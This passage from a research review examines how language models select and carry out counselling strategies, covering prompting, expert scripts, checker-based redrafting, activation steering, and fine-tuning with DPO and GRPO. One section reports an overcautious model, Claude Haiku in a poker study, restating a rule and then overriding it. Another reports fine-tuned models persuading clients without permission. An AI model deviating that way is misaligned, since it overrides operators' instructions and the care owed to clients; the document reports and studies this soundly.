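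Tulu was trained without comparisons between replies, so instruction training may increase the bias before preference tuning begins. This evidence comes from only one pair of models. Instruction training also doesn't explain the whole bias, since the original LLaMA 2 already picked affirmation almost twice as often as the human supporters did.

Always choosing the most probable strategy can also exaggerate a slight preference. Whenever a planner gives reassurance a probability of 30%, questions and reflections 25% each, and suggestions 20%, it will choose reassurance. Ye and colleagues' own planner, which they fine-tuned on ESConv, chooses this way. It used affirmation and reassurance in 25.3% of turns, compared with 15.4% in ESConv. The planner was also responding to simulated help-seekers with a wider range of problems, which may account for some of the increase.

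### Are the labels to blame?

Bai and colleagues argue that the way researchers set the task exaggerates the bias. Supporters in ESConv often send several messages in a row. Earlier tests sometimes cut the conversation between two of these messages and asked the model for the next one, without telling it that it was continuing the supporter's turn. The model also had to choose a single strategy, even if it would naturally have reassured the person and then asked a question.

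When Bai and colleagues let models write whole turns using any number of strategies, no single strategy dominated. Most of the models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, often used affirmation, reflection, questions and suggestions. DeepSeek-R1 asked questions and made suggestions more often than the human supporters did.

Bai and colleagues' test is the most direct test of any explanation, and it shows that models don't avoid questions when they have room for them. But it changed several things at once. The prompt included two worked examples, and in Kang and colleagues' tests two examples were enough to reduce GPT-4's B from 1.35 to 0.90. Bai and colleagues also counted how often each strategy appeared rather than its share of the total, so a model that uses three strategies in every turn will seem to use all of them often. According to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies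 within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, only 1.9% of human supporters' turns contain three or more strategies.

Labels could also explain two seemingly contradictory results for GPT-3.5. In Kang and colleagues' test, it chose to make suggestions about half as often as the human supporters. In Chiu and colleagues' test, it offered solutions 23.1 percentage points more often than human therapists. The human standards differed, because MI therapists try to avoid unsolicited advice and ESConv supporters gave plenty of it. The studies also measured different things. Kang and colleagues recorded the strategy the model named before writing, while Chiu and colleagues used a classifier to identify the moves in the finished reply. A reply that GPT-3.5 labelled as affirmation could easily have given advice too. An operator who wants to know which strategies a model overuses should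 therefore check its replies as well as the strategies it names.

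## Do plans, scripts and checks hold a model to a strategy without retraining?

Many operators use a model they can't retrain, such as one available only over the internet. They can still change its prompt, give it text to use, or check its replies before anyone sees them. If they run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), they can also alter its internal calculations while it writes. The simplest option is to ask the model to criticise and rewrite its own reply, but in Kang and colleagues' tests this made ChatGPT's choice of strategies worse. The other options either give the model more specific guidance or make some decisions for it.

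### Naming the strategy before replying

Sun and colleagues had models name a motivational interviewing code before writing each reply. They then prompted the models to follow that code strictly and to ask questions only if the code was a type of question.

Six MI experts rated replies to 100 conversation excerpts. Replies written with a named strategy scored significantly higher for fitting the conversation and for following MI principles. The experts also agreed more strongly that the strategy had guided these replies, but this was almost inevitable because the prompt for the other replies named no strategy.

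Experts can rate a reply highly even when it doesn't strictly follow the planned strategy. In one published example, a client who smokes about five cigarettes a day says things are going well, and the model selects "affirm" and "closed question" as its next moves. The reply includes praise, an open question about how the client feels about their current smoking, and a question about whether they would like to change anything. The open question wasn't one of the selected moves, but experts still gave the reply the top score of 5 on all five criteria for wording.

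GPT-4 named the same strategy as the human counsellor 50% of the time with AnnoMI's three broad categories and 34% of the time with BiMISC's sixteen finer ones. But the experts rated GPT-4's strategies as more suitable than the counsellors', so GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong when it chose a different one.

Sun and colleagues also used BLEU to measure word overlap with the human counsellors' replies. In this test they gave the models the recorded strategy instead of having them predict one, so the results show only how well the models used a correct label. GPT-4's score rose from 13.6 to 14.3 on AnnoMI and from 10.9 to 13.7 on BiMISC, while Llama 3 8B's did not change on either.

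Some of the larger gains came from models that could hardly do the task without guidance. On BiMISC, Llama 2 13B's BERTScore rose from 20 to 82 when it was given a named strategy. Nearly all the other scores in the test were above 80, so the 20 suggests that most of its unguided replies were empty or unusable. Naming a strategy may have helped it mainly by making the task clearer.

Lay people reacted differently from the experts. The 55 lay raters scored GPT-4's unguided replies higher than its guided ones for appropriateness, coherence and empathy, though only the difference in empathy was statistically significant (3.94 against 3.68 out of 5 on AnnoMI). The guided replies on that dataset were less than half as long as the unguided ones, which may explain part of the difference. Raters slightly preferred the guided replies of Vicuna, a smaller open model, so the preference for unguided replies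 may be specific to GPT-4.

### The same method in cognitive behavioural therapy

In *Steering the Compass*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to CBT. They built StratCBT, a dataset of 9,688 synthetic counselling sessions in which every counsellor turn uses one of eight strategies. In "guidance", for example, the counsellor explores the client's thoughts and feelings, and in "cognitive reframing" helps the client identify a distorted way of thinking.

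Eleven models wrote counsellor turns with and without a predicted strategy. BLEU rose for every one of them. The table shows five.

| | BLEU without a strategy | BLEU with a strategy | Correct strategy predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.1 | 13.2 | 55% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.5 | 8.1 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 6.4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on StratCBT | 23.0 | 23.6 | 81% |

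BLEU doesn't measure adherence. These scores also partly reflect how closely a model's wording and choice of strategy match Gemini's, because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the sessions and labelled the strategies in them. This probably explains much of Gemini's lead. Gemini correctly predicted "story-telling", in which the counsellor retells the client's experience as a chain of events, thoughts and feelings, 87% of the time. None of the other five models without fine-tuning exceeded 9.4%.

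Gemini also had descriptions of the strategies in its prompt when it wrote the sessions. Giving another model a strategy's definition may therefore bring its wording closer to Gemini's even if it doesn't carry out the strategy any better. That would help explain why GPT-4o's BLEU rose even though it predicted the wrong strategy nearly two thirds of the time.

Wang and colleagues use only selected examples to show that the model follows its strategy. In one, the model without a strategy asks the client for evidence about a belief and asks how they might reframe it, which rushes the client into changing a thought they have barely examined. With "guidance" as its strategy, the model asks only about the reasoning behind the client's feelings. In another, the client has already described a negative thought and its effects, but the model without a strategy asks about them again. With a strategy,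 it summarises them and moves on. An operator would hope for these improvements, but a count of how often they occur would be much better evidence.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o play 20 clients and compared a fine-tuned Ministral-8B that named its strategies with ordinary GPT-4o. Ministral scored higher on CBT skills, but the comparison can't separate the effect of naming strategies from that of fine-tuning.

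### Does the model do what it has just said it will do?

Naming a strategy helps only if the model then acts on it. Whether it does is easier to study in a game, where a program can read every action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and announce each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action differed from the announced decision only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

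The labelled line was important for measuring this. When a simple program instead guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the models' reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite. The program often mistook an option that the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. A researcher who infers a counselling model's intended strategy from its free-text reasoning could easily make the same mistake.

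The models had more trouble applying a rule. Wang had them compare equity, roughly the player's chance of winning, with pot odds, the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot. They were to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. They had to write down both numbers, the rule and their decision.

In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly repeated the rule, which required a raise, but then chose to call because its hand had only "marginal strength". Haiku made this kind of error in 11.3% of its decisions and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 3.1%. Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of its errors, so it wasn't simply bad at comparing numbers.

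Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of its hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions in that experiment. Including the rule in the prompt without making the models show their working did not reliably bring their play closer to the rule.

An operator might give a counselling model a similar rule, such as "if the client sounds unsure about changing, reflect both sides and don't advise". The poker results suggest that the model could repeat this rule, identify the client as unsure, and still decide to advise because the situation seems to warrant it. Telling it to make no exceptions might help. But the finding that models almost always do what they announce is less reassuring for counselling than for poker, because a program carries out the word "call", while a model that announces a reflection still has to write one.

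### Plans with several steps

Keeping to a longer plan is harder. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The tasks involved websites, software repairs and ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Each agent wrote a plan, then chose its actions one at a time with the plan in its prompt.

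A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. Depending on the model, agents kept 42% to 68% of their plans on one set of web tasks and 28% to 45% on another, but only 22% to 27% in ALFWorld and 12% to 25% when repairing software. In ALFWorld, the rate fell sharply as plans got longer.

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
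|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 6–7 | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

A longer plan gives the agent more chances to miss a step, so some decline is inevitable. If every step had the same chance of success, an average of 41% for plans with 4–5 steps would imply about 28% for 6–7 steps and 17% for 8–10. The actual averages were 12% and less than 1%. Forgetting the plan is only one possible reason for this steeper fall. The tasks with longer plans may also have been harder, and the agents had a limited number of actions.

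The exact percentages are also uncertain. Two people who checked 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly on which plans the agents had kept (kappa 0.35), and agreement between them and the program was about as weak. Leaving a plan is not always a mistake, since an agent may learn something that makes the plan obsolete.

Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the plan. In one version, the model divided the task into subgoals and the software gave them to it in order. DeepSeek succeeded in 84% of ALFWorld tasks with this version, compared with 48% when the plan was only in the prompt. The software kept the steps in order, but DeepSeek finished all of them in only 37% of tasks before running out of actions.

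A therapy chatbot could work similarly, with software that moves the session from the agenda to last week's homework and then to a particular thought. This would keep the model from skipping stages, though it could still handle them badly. An operator who also wants to control what the model says within each stage can give it a script.

### Expert scripts

Many older therapy chatbots used only lines that experts had written. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scripts could guide a modern model. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote 1,876 lines for conversations about physical activity, using techniques from motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioral therapy. The dialogues branched according to the client's answers.

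In the first study, 43 people each talked to four chatbots. One followed the script word for word. The other three used GPT-4o. Of these, one was given only the technique and the topic, one had been fine-tuned on the scripts, and one received the permitted next lines in its prompt at every turn and adapted them to the conversation.

| Chatbot | Scripted questions asked | Topics brought to an end | Participants' rating for MI (out of 5) |
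|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | 98.8% | 100% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o with technique and topic only | 12.6% | 85.7% | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the scripts | 70.2% | 71.4% | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o prompted with the script | 96.4% | 97.6% | 3.74 |

With the script in its prompt, GPT-4o stayed almost as close to the experts' questions as the fixed chatbot did, and participants liked it better. One participant noticed that it could answer their questions and then return to the earlier topic. Fine-tuning worked less well here, perhaps because the fine-tuned model had to reproduce the branching structure from training, while the prompted model was given the relevant part at each turn.

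The GPT-4o that was given only the topic didn't have the scripted questions, so its 12.6% isn't a failure to follow instructions. It may have asked other questions that were just as suitable.

The figures also barely reflect unwanted moves, so a chatbot could ask every scripted question and add advice each time without lowering its score. Participants rated the chatbot's MI by judging, for example, whether it had helped them feel hopeful about changing. A trained coder might not consider a conversation good MI just because it made the participant hopeful.

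### Scripting only the riskier moves

Writing a full script is a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues also designed a version that uses only part of it. At each turn, one model call chooses whether to ask a question, reflect or give advice. For a question or advice, a second call picks a suitable line written by the experts and rephrases it. For a reflection, the model writes its own. This requires 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 37.5% of the full script.

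This division makes sense because a reflection depends on what the client has just said, so an expert can't easily write it in advance, while bad health advice could do more harm than a clumsy reflection. The division also makes some strategies easier to exclude. An operator who wants no advice could remove that option and its scripted lines, though the model could still give advice in a reflection or add it when rephrasing a question.

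Sun and colleagues tested the partial script in a 10-day field study with 21 people. Everyone used the fixed chatbot for five days. For the other five, one group used GPT-4o with the full script and the other used it with the partial script. The two GPT-4o versions received similar ratings, including for MI (3.83 and 3.90) and empathy (3.54 and 3.70), and no difference was statistically significant.

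This result doesn't establish that the two versions work equally well, because each group had only about ten people. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in empathy would extend about 0.8 points either side of the observed 0.16 on a five-point scale, so the partial script could be noticeably better or worse. Sun and colleagues also counted the lines experts had to write, not the hours they worked, so the saving in labour could be larger or smaller than 62.5%.

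### Generating several replies and checking them

Another option is to let the model write freely but send only a reply that passes a check. A classifier or an LLM judge checks each draft, and if one fails, the software has the model write another.

Suppose 70% of a model's drafts follow the instruction to reflect and give no advice. The checker passes 90% of the good drafts (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the bad ones (its specificity). Out of 100 drafts:

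- 70 are good, and the checker passes 63 of them.
- 30 are bad, and the checker passes 9 of them.

Of the 72 drafts that pass, 63 are good, so adherence rises from 70% to 87.5%. This is fairly cheap, because the software needs only 100/72, or about 1.4, drafts per reply on average. In general, if a is the share of good drafts, the share of good replies among those that pass is

a × sensitivity / [a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)]

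Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some draft will pass, but it can't raise adherence above 87.5%. If the software allows only two attempts and sends the second draft whatever the verdict, adherence is 82.6%. With four attempts it is 87.1%. After that, only a better checker or a better model would help much. With the same model and the same sensitivity, the limit depends on specificity as follows:

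| Specificity | Highest possible adherence |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.70 | 87.5% |
| 0.50 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 70% |

In the bottom row, the checker passes good and bad drafts at the same rate, so checking does not improve adherence. Some real judges are only slightly better than this on difficult skills. In Pillai and colleagues' study of therapy for psychosis, Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy for guided discovery was at most 0.55. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, using it as a checker would raise adherence from 70% to only 74%. A checker can also be too strict to use. GPT-4.1 found no complex reflections in Cardozo and colleagues' messages. If it behaved the same way as a checker, it would reject every draft and the software would never send a message.

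Small improvements per reply can still add up over a conversation. With the 90%/70% checker, a model that avoids advice in 95% of turns would avoid it in 98.3%. Its chance of giving no advice in 14 independent turns would rise from 49% to about 78%.

### When more drafts don't help

These calculations assume that every draft has the same chance of being good, but some turns are much harder than others. In the most extreme case, the model would always succeed in 70% of turns and always fail in the other 30%. New drafts would then be useless, because in the hard turns the software would keep redrafting until the checker passed a bad draft.

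The checker's mistakes may follow a pattern too. If it doesn't recognise advice phrased as a question, it will pass every "Have you thought about nicotine gum?" The problem gets worse if the software writes many drafts and sends the highest-scoring one, since this favours whatever the checker overrates. In Suhas BN and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 gave high marks to warm replies that interrupted trauma therapy. Choosing the best of twenty drafts by its scores could produce more of these interruptions than sending the first draft.

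Oota and colleagues' agents provide some evidence on choosing among attempts, although the goal was to complete a task. In "search" mode, an agent wrote roughly three plans and tried each one, and a judge used a rubric to choose the best attempt. This gave DeepSeek its highest success rate in ALFWorld, 92%. But Gemma succeeded in only 50% of tasks, slightly less than its 52% with a single fixed plan. When Gemma had three tries with the version that hands out subgoals, at least one try succeeded in 81% of tasks. The two versions use different kinds of plan, but the gap between 50% and 81% suggests that Gemma often produced a good attempt, which a judge would still have had to pick out.

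The checker also shouldn't be the only source of the final adherence score. Every reply the software sends after a successful check has passed by definition, so its score would be 100% even when the true figure was 87.5%. To find the true figure, someone has to hand-code a sample of the replies that users received.

An operator also has to decide what happens if every draft fails. Sending the last one is risky, because in the example only 7 of the 28 rejected drafts are good. It would be safer to send a line an expert has already approved, such as an open question from a script like Sun and colleagues'.

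### Steering the model's internal activations

With an open-weight model, an operator can also try to change how the model calculates its reply. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Activation steering changes these numbers to try to make the model more or less likely to use a particular strategy.

A common way to do this starts with two sets of examples, one that uses the strategy and one that doesn't. Let m₁ be the average activation for the first set at some layer, and m₀ the average for the second. The steering vector is the difference between them:

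v = m₁ − m₀

While the model writes, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the averages are m₁ = (3, 1) and m₀ = (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 2).

To discourage a strategy, the software can use a negative α, or remove the part of h that points along v:

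h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

Here h · v means multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results. In the example, h · v is 2 and v · v is 4, so the software subtracts half of v and the activation becomes (0, 2).

Steering could help a model keep to a strategy in a long conversation because the software can add the same vector at every token, whereas later text can weaken the effect of an instruction given at the start. But the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the replies with reflections are also shorter and sadder than the others, adding the vector may make the model's replies shorter and sadder without producing reflections. Using pairs of replies to the same client that differ only in strategy would reduce this problem.

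Adding the same vector throughout a reply is also a crude way to express many instructions. "Reflect, then ask an open question" requires one strategy in the first sentence and another in the second, so the software would have to detect when to switch vectors.

### Detecting persuasion strategies inside a model

Steering works only if the model's activations contain information about the strategy in a usable form. Researchers look for this information with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained one to distinguish logical, emotional and credibility appeals, using only about 100 examples of each. The activations came from Llama 3.2 3B as it read conversations that GPT-4o had written.

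The probe calculates

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training. They turn the activation h into a score for each of the three appeals. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

In one PersuasionForGood conversation between two people, the probe's probability for a credibility appeal peaked at turns 11, 17 and 19, and the persuader did appeal to credibility in all three. But the probability was already fairly high before turn 10, when there was no clear credibility appeal. This may be partly because the probe has no "none of these" option, so it has to divide 100% among the three appeals even when the turn is only a greeting.

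The probe's overall accuracy is hard to judge because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only weakly on the strategies in PersuasionForGood (kappa 0.33). Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore did not treat either set of labels as correct. They measured how close the probe's probabilities were to those of a stronger GPT-4 model, and report that probes can do better than prompting a model to identify the strategy. This means the probe is good at imitating GPT-4's judgements, which a human coder might not share.

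Their other probes sometimes responded to the wrong features of a conversation. A probe for successful persuasion responded to the friendly goodbye at the end of a failed attempt, and the score from a probe for agreeableness fell when the listener asked a clarifying question. Steering a model with the persuasion probe's direction might therefore produce more pleasantries instead of better arguments.

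Jaipersaud and colleagues used their probes only to detect strategies, and detection doesn't show that steering would work. Let w be the row of W that gives the score for credibility appeals. Adding αw to the activation raises that score by α(w · w), even if the model's next words stay the same. A proper test would have the model reply to the same messages with and without the added vector, then have people label the strategies in both sets of replies without knowing which set is which. It would also need to compare steering with a plain instruction, which is much easier to use.

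For now, probes look more promising as checkers. They are much faster than an LLM judge if the software has already saved the activations. But an operator needs the probe's sensitivity and specificity to estimate how much such a check would raise adherence, and both are difficult to measure when the people and models that supply the labels agree as poorly as they did here.

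## How far does training on strategies improve adherence?

An operator who can retrain a model can try to change its habits instead of working around them. The result depends on what the training rewards. Supervised fine-tuning rewards reproducing a recorded reply, and preference optimisation rewards making one reply more likely relative to another. Reinforcement learning can use any score as the reward, such as agreement with a recorded strategy or a rating of CBT skill.

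### Imitating labelled dialogue

The simplest method puts a label for the strategy, called a *control code*, in front of each reply in the training data. Hsu and colleagues gave DialoGPT the label as part of its input. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote the label itself and then the reply. If h is the conversation so far, s the recorded strategy and y the recorded reply, fine-tuning minimises this loss, added up over all the training examples:

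L = −log P(s, y | h) = −log P(s | h) − log P(y | h, s)

The first term of the loss trains selection, because it falls when the model gives the recorded strategy a higher probability. The second trains execution, because it falls when the model gives the recorded wording a higher probability after the strategy label. The wording usually makes up most of the loss, since a label is only a few tokens long and a reply is often dozens.

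Neither term compares the recorded reply with the alternatives. Suppose a help-seeker has just described a bereavement, and the human supporter replied with a reflection. An open question would also have been fine, but advice would have hurt.

| | Reflection | Question | Advice | Loss for the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Model B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.69 |

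Both models have the same loss, −ln 0.5, even though B would give hurtful advice half the time. From thousands of similar conversations, a model can learn that supporters rarely give advice at such moments. But a good strategy that is uncommon would look the same in the data as a harmful one.

### Three models fine-tuned for motivational interviewing

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of imitation, without strategy labels, to teach models MI in Chinese. They had GPT-4 rewrite 2,040 ordinary counselling conversations in the style of MI and removed unsuitable replies by hand. They then fine-tuned Baichuan2-7B, ChatGLM-4-9B and a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of these.

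On the other 40, fine-tuning raised BLEU-4 from about 2 to about 6 for all three models. GPT-4 had also written the reference replies, so the increase mainly shows that the models' wording moved closer to GPT-4's.

For a better test, two researchers played clients in ten conversations with each fine-tuned model. Two trained graduate students then coded these 30 conversations with the MITI, along with 30 real MI dialogues from AnnoMI that Hu and colleagues had translated into Chinese. The coders did not know which were which.

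| | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 | Real dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score (1–5) | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Relational score (1–5) | 3.61 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.95 |
| Share of reflections that were complex | 31% | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Reflections per question | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Giving information, times per conversation | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Persuading without permission, times per conversation | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
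| Client–counsellor exchanges per conversation | 18 | 17 | 19 | 58 |

(The technical score averages the ratings for encouraging talk of change and softening talk of staying the same. The relational score averages partnership and empathy.)

The two global scores are close to the human ones, but this is weak evidence of human-level skill. ChatGLM-4 scored exactly 4 on all four ratings with no variation, so the ratings did not distinguish its better conversations from its worse ones. The human average probably also includes some bad counselling, since 23 of AnnoMI's 133 sessions are labelled low quality and a random sample of 30 would contain about five of them.

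The real dialogues had about three times as many exchanges as the models' dialogues but fewer counted attempts at persuasion, so the models persuaded without permission five to eight times as often per exchange. The models' turns were about twice as long, which explains only part of the difference. Hu and colleagues describe this behaviour as infrequent in both groups, but it should worry an operator who has ruled out unsolicited advice.

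The models also used fewer complex reflections than the human counsellors. Nearly all the reflections from the larger models that Jha and colleagues prompted were complex, so this isn't a weakness of language models in general. The smaller models may have used fewer because the conversations GPT-4 rewrote, which they learned to imitate, contained few.

The coders did not rate the models before fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much of the models' MI skill came from training. It measures the judged quality of whole conversations and doesn't separate how well the models chose strategies from how well they carried them out. The coders' standard was at least independent of the training, because supervised fine-tuning uses no judge or reward.

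### Learning from pairs of replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds the missing comparison. Each training example contains a conversation x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference. Let

d = log [P(y₊ | x) / P_ref(y₊ | x)] − log [P(y₋ | x) / P_ref(y₋ | x)]

L = −log σ(βd), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here d is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one since training began, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, d is ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. A pair with advice as the rejected reply would therefore train Model B directly against giving advice, which the recorded reflection alone could not do.

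Only the difference matters, though. If the preferred reply became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, d would again be ln 4. DPO can therefore make both replies less likely and replies that appear in no pair more likely. The model can also learn any other difference between the two replies, such as their length.

### Searching for better and worse strategies

Someone has to decide which strategy in a pair is worse. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, left this to an automatic search. They started with 100 conversations from ExTES and merged its 16 strategies into eight. GPT-4o-mini played both the help-seeker and the supporter, while other model calls ranked the strategies and scored the results. The method, called Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible conversations by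 repeating four steps:

1. Pick a branch, favouring those with high scores and those the search has seldom tried.
2. Write a reply that uses that branch's strategy, and the help-seeker's answer to it.
3. Continue the conversation for a few turns, using the top-ranked strategy each time.
4. Score those turns and update the average score of every earlier step on the branch.

The score for a turn is

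R = (E + I + H + αS) / 10 + b

where E, I, H and S are ratings for empathy, information, human-likeness and choice of strategy. The number α gives extra weight to strategy, and b shifts the scale so that poor turns score below zero.

Zhao and colleagues kept conversations in which every supporter turn scored above a threshold. They paired each of these preferred turns with rejected alternatives, which were replies at the same point in the conversation that scored below the threshold. The dataset has 423 conversations and 14,383 utterances, of which 8,157 are rejected alternatives. People who compared 100 of the pairs judged the preferred reply's strategy better in 61% of comparisons and the rejected reply's better in 15%.

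The table compares DPO on these pairs with supervised fine-tuning on conversations from the same dataset. Q measures the match with the recorded strategies, and B measures preference bias.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B: Q / B | Qwen2.5-7B: Q / B | Gemma 2 9B: Q / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8 / 1.18 | 19.8 / 2.47 | 31.3 / 1.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.3 / 2.65 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 31.4 / 1.55 |
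| DPO, rejected strategy picked at random | 31.8 / 2.65 | 22.9 / 2.19 | 29.9 / 1.22 |
| DPO, rejected strategy found by search | 34.5 / 1.11 | 23.2 / 2.09 | 35.8 / 1.23 |

These gains are in strategy selection. DPO with searched pairs beat supervised fine-tuning on both measures for all three models. However, it raised Gemma's bias in a second set of runs, which updated all the models' weights. The search clearly helped LLaMA and Gemma. For Qwen, a randomly chosen bad strategy worked almost as well as a searched one, so most of its small improvement came from having any contrast.

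Human evaluators also preferred the DPO replies. Depending on the criterion, they chose the DPO reply in 58% to 68% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's reply in 16% to 22%. Length may explain part of this preference. The preferred replies in the training pairs averaged 29 words and the rejected ones 23, so DPO may have taught the models to write longer replies.

Neither test measured whether a reply carried out the strategy it named, so the study provides little evidence about execution. The model that scored the search supplied only the training signal, while the results came from ExTES's labels and from human judgments. But ChatGPT wrote the ExTES conversations, so a high Q on that dataset means agreement with ChatGPT's choices.

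*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* describes a related method that also learns from what happens several turns later. It gives each point in a searched conversation a value F and trains the model so that, between any two points,

log F(later) − log F(earlier) = the sum of log P(strategy) for the choices in between

A good or bad turn late in the conversation can therefore change the probability of a strategy near its start. On ESConv, the trained model's macro F1 for choosing strategies was 63.6, compared with 59.5 for Claude 3.5 and 55.2 for GPT-4o. These scores are more than twice the best that Zhou and colleagues report on ESConv, so the two tests must differ substantially and their scores aren't comparable. This gain, too, is in selecting strategies, and it is measured against recorded labels rather than by the model that scored the search.

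### Penalising one mistake

Training on preference pairs that differ in a single fault can have side effects. When a client argues against changing, a motivational interviewing (MI) counsellor should "roll with resistance", which means accepting the client's position while keeping the subject of change open. A counsellor can fail by arguing back (confrontation) or by dropping the subject (capitulation). *Rolling With Resistance* used DPO to train Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on sets of pairs that had the same preferred replies and differed only in which of these two failures the rejected replies showed.

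Before training, the three models confronted the client in 24% to 60% of sampled replies and capitulated in 3% to 8.5%. In every training run, penalising confrontation made all three worse at keeping the conversation on the subject of change. It made only two of them more attuned to the client. Penalising capitulation had almost no effect, presumably because the models rarely capitulated before training.

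A prompt alone raised attunement without this drawback, so an operator with a confrontational model should probably try a better prompt before training it.

This experiment comes closer to measuring execution, because the situation determines which move the counsellor should make. The researchers used different families of models to write the training replies, label them and judge the results, so the final judge did not supply the training signal. Human coders hardly agreed on goal persistence, so that measure remains the weak point.

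### Rewarding accuracy and confidence

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a recorded reply or a ready-made pair. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same conversation and a scoring rule gives each a reward R. Training then makes a reply more or less likely according to

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on labelled dialogue and then used GRPO with a reward for both accuracy and confidence. They sampled ten replies for each conversation. Let c be the share that named the recorded strategy and pₛ the share that named strategy s. With n strategies on the list, the variety of the answers is

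E = −Σ pₛ ln pₛ / ln n

which is 0 if all the replies name the same strategy and 1 if they are spread evenly over all n. The reward is

- c + (1 − E) if at least one reply named the recorded strategy
- E if none did

minus a small penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The idea is to make the model more consistent where it has some knowledge and more exploratory where it has none. Here is what the formula gives with eight strategies when the human supporter asked a question:

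| Strategies in the ten replies | c | E | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 affirmations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 affirmations, 5 suggestions | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 questions, 2 each of four other strategies | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 1 question, 9 affirmations | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 10 questions | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

A model that always asks a question gets the highest reward, as it should. But a model that affirms nine times out of ten gets more than twice the reward of one that asks a question twice as often and varies its other answers. In such cases, the confidence reward can reinforce the habit it is meant to break.

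The method still worked fairly well overall. Zhou and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the correct strategy and the required format.

| | Fine-tuning only: Q / B | Ordinary GRPO: Q / B | Accuracy and confidence: Q / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv, Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 / 1.79 | 26.3 / 1.73 | 26.2 / 1.12 |
| ESConv, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 21.8 / 1.30 | 22.7 / 1.27 | 24.3 / 1.03 |
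| ExTES, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 / 1.06 | 46.0 / 0.65 | 47.5 / 0.64 |
| ExTES, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 41.3 / 0.83 | 45.8 / 0.75 | 48.8 / 0.73 |

Most of the rise in Q came from rewarding the right strategy, except for LLaMA on ESConv. The confidence term clearly reduced bias on ESConv but barely changed it on ExTES. Results were unstable when Zhou and colleagues rewarded variety or consistency but not accuracy.

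Three annotators compared replies for 50 ESConv conversations. They preferred the new method to ordinary GRPO in about 40% of comparisons and the reverse in about 26%, so judged quality also improved a little. The main gain is again in strategy selection. No LLM judge supplied the reward, but training and testing both treat one recorded choice as the right answer, so a higher Q may partly show that the model learned the habits of a particular group of supporters.

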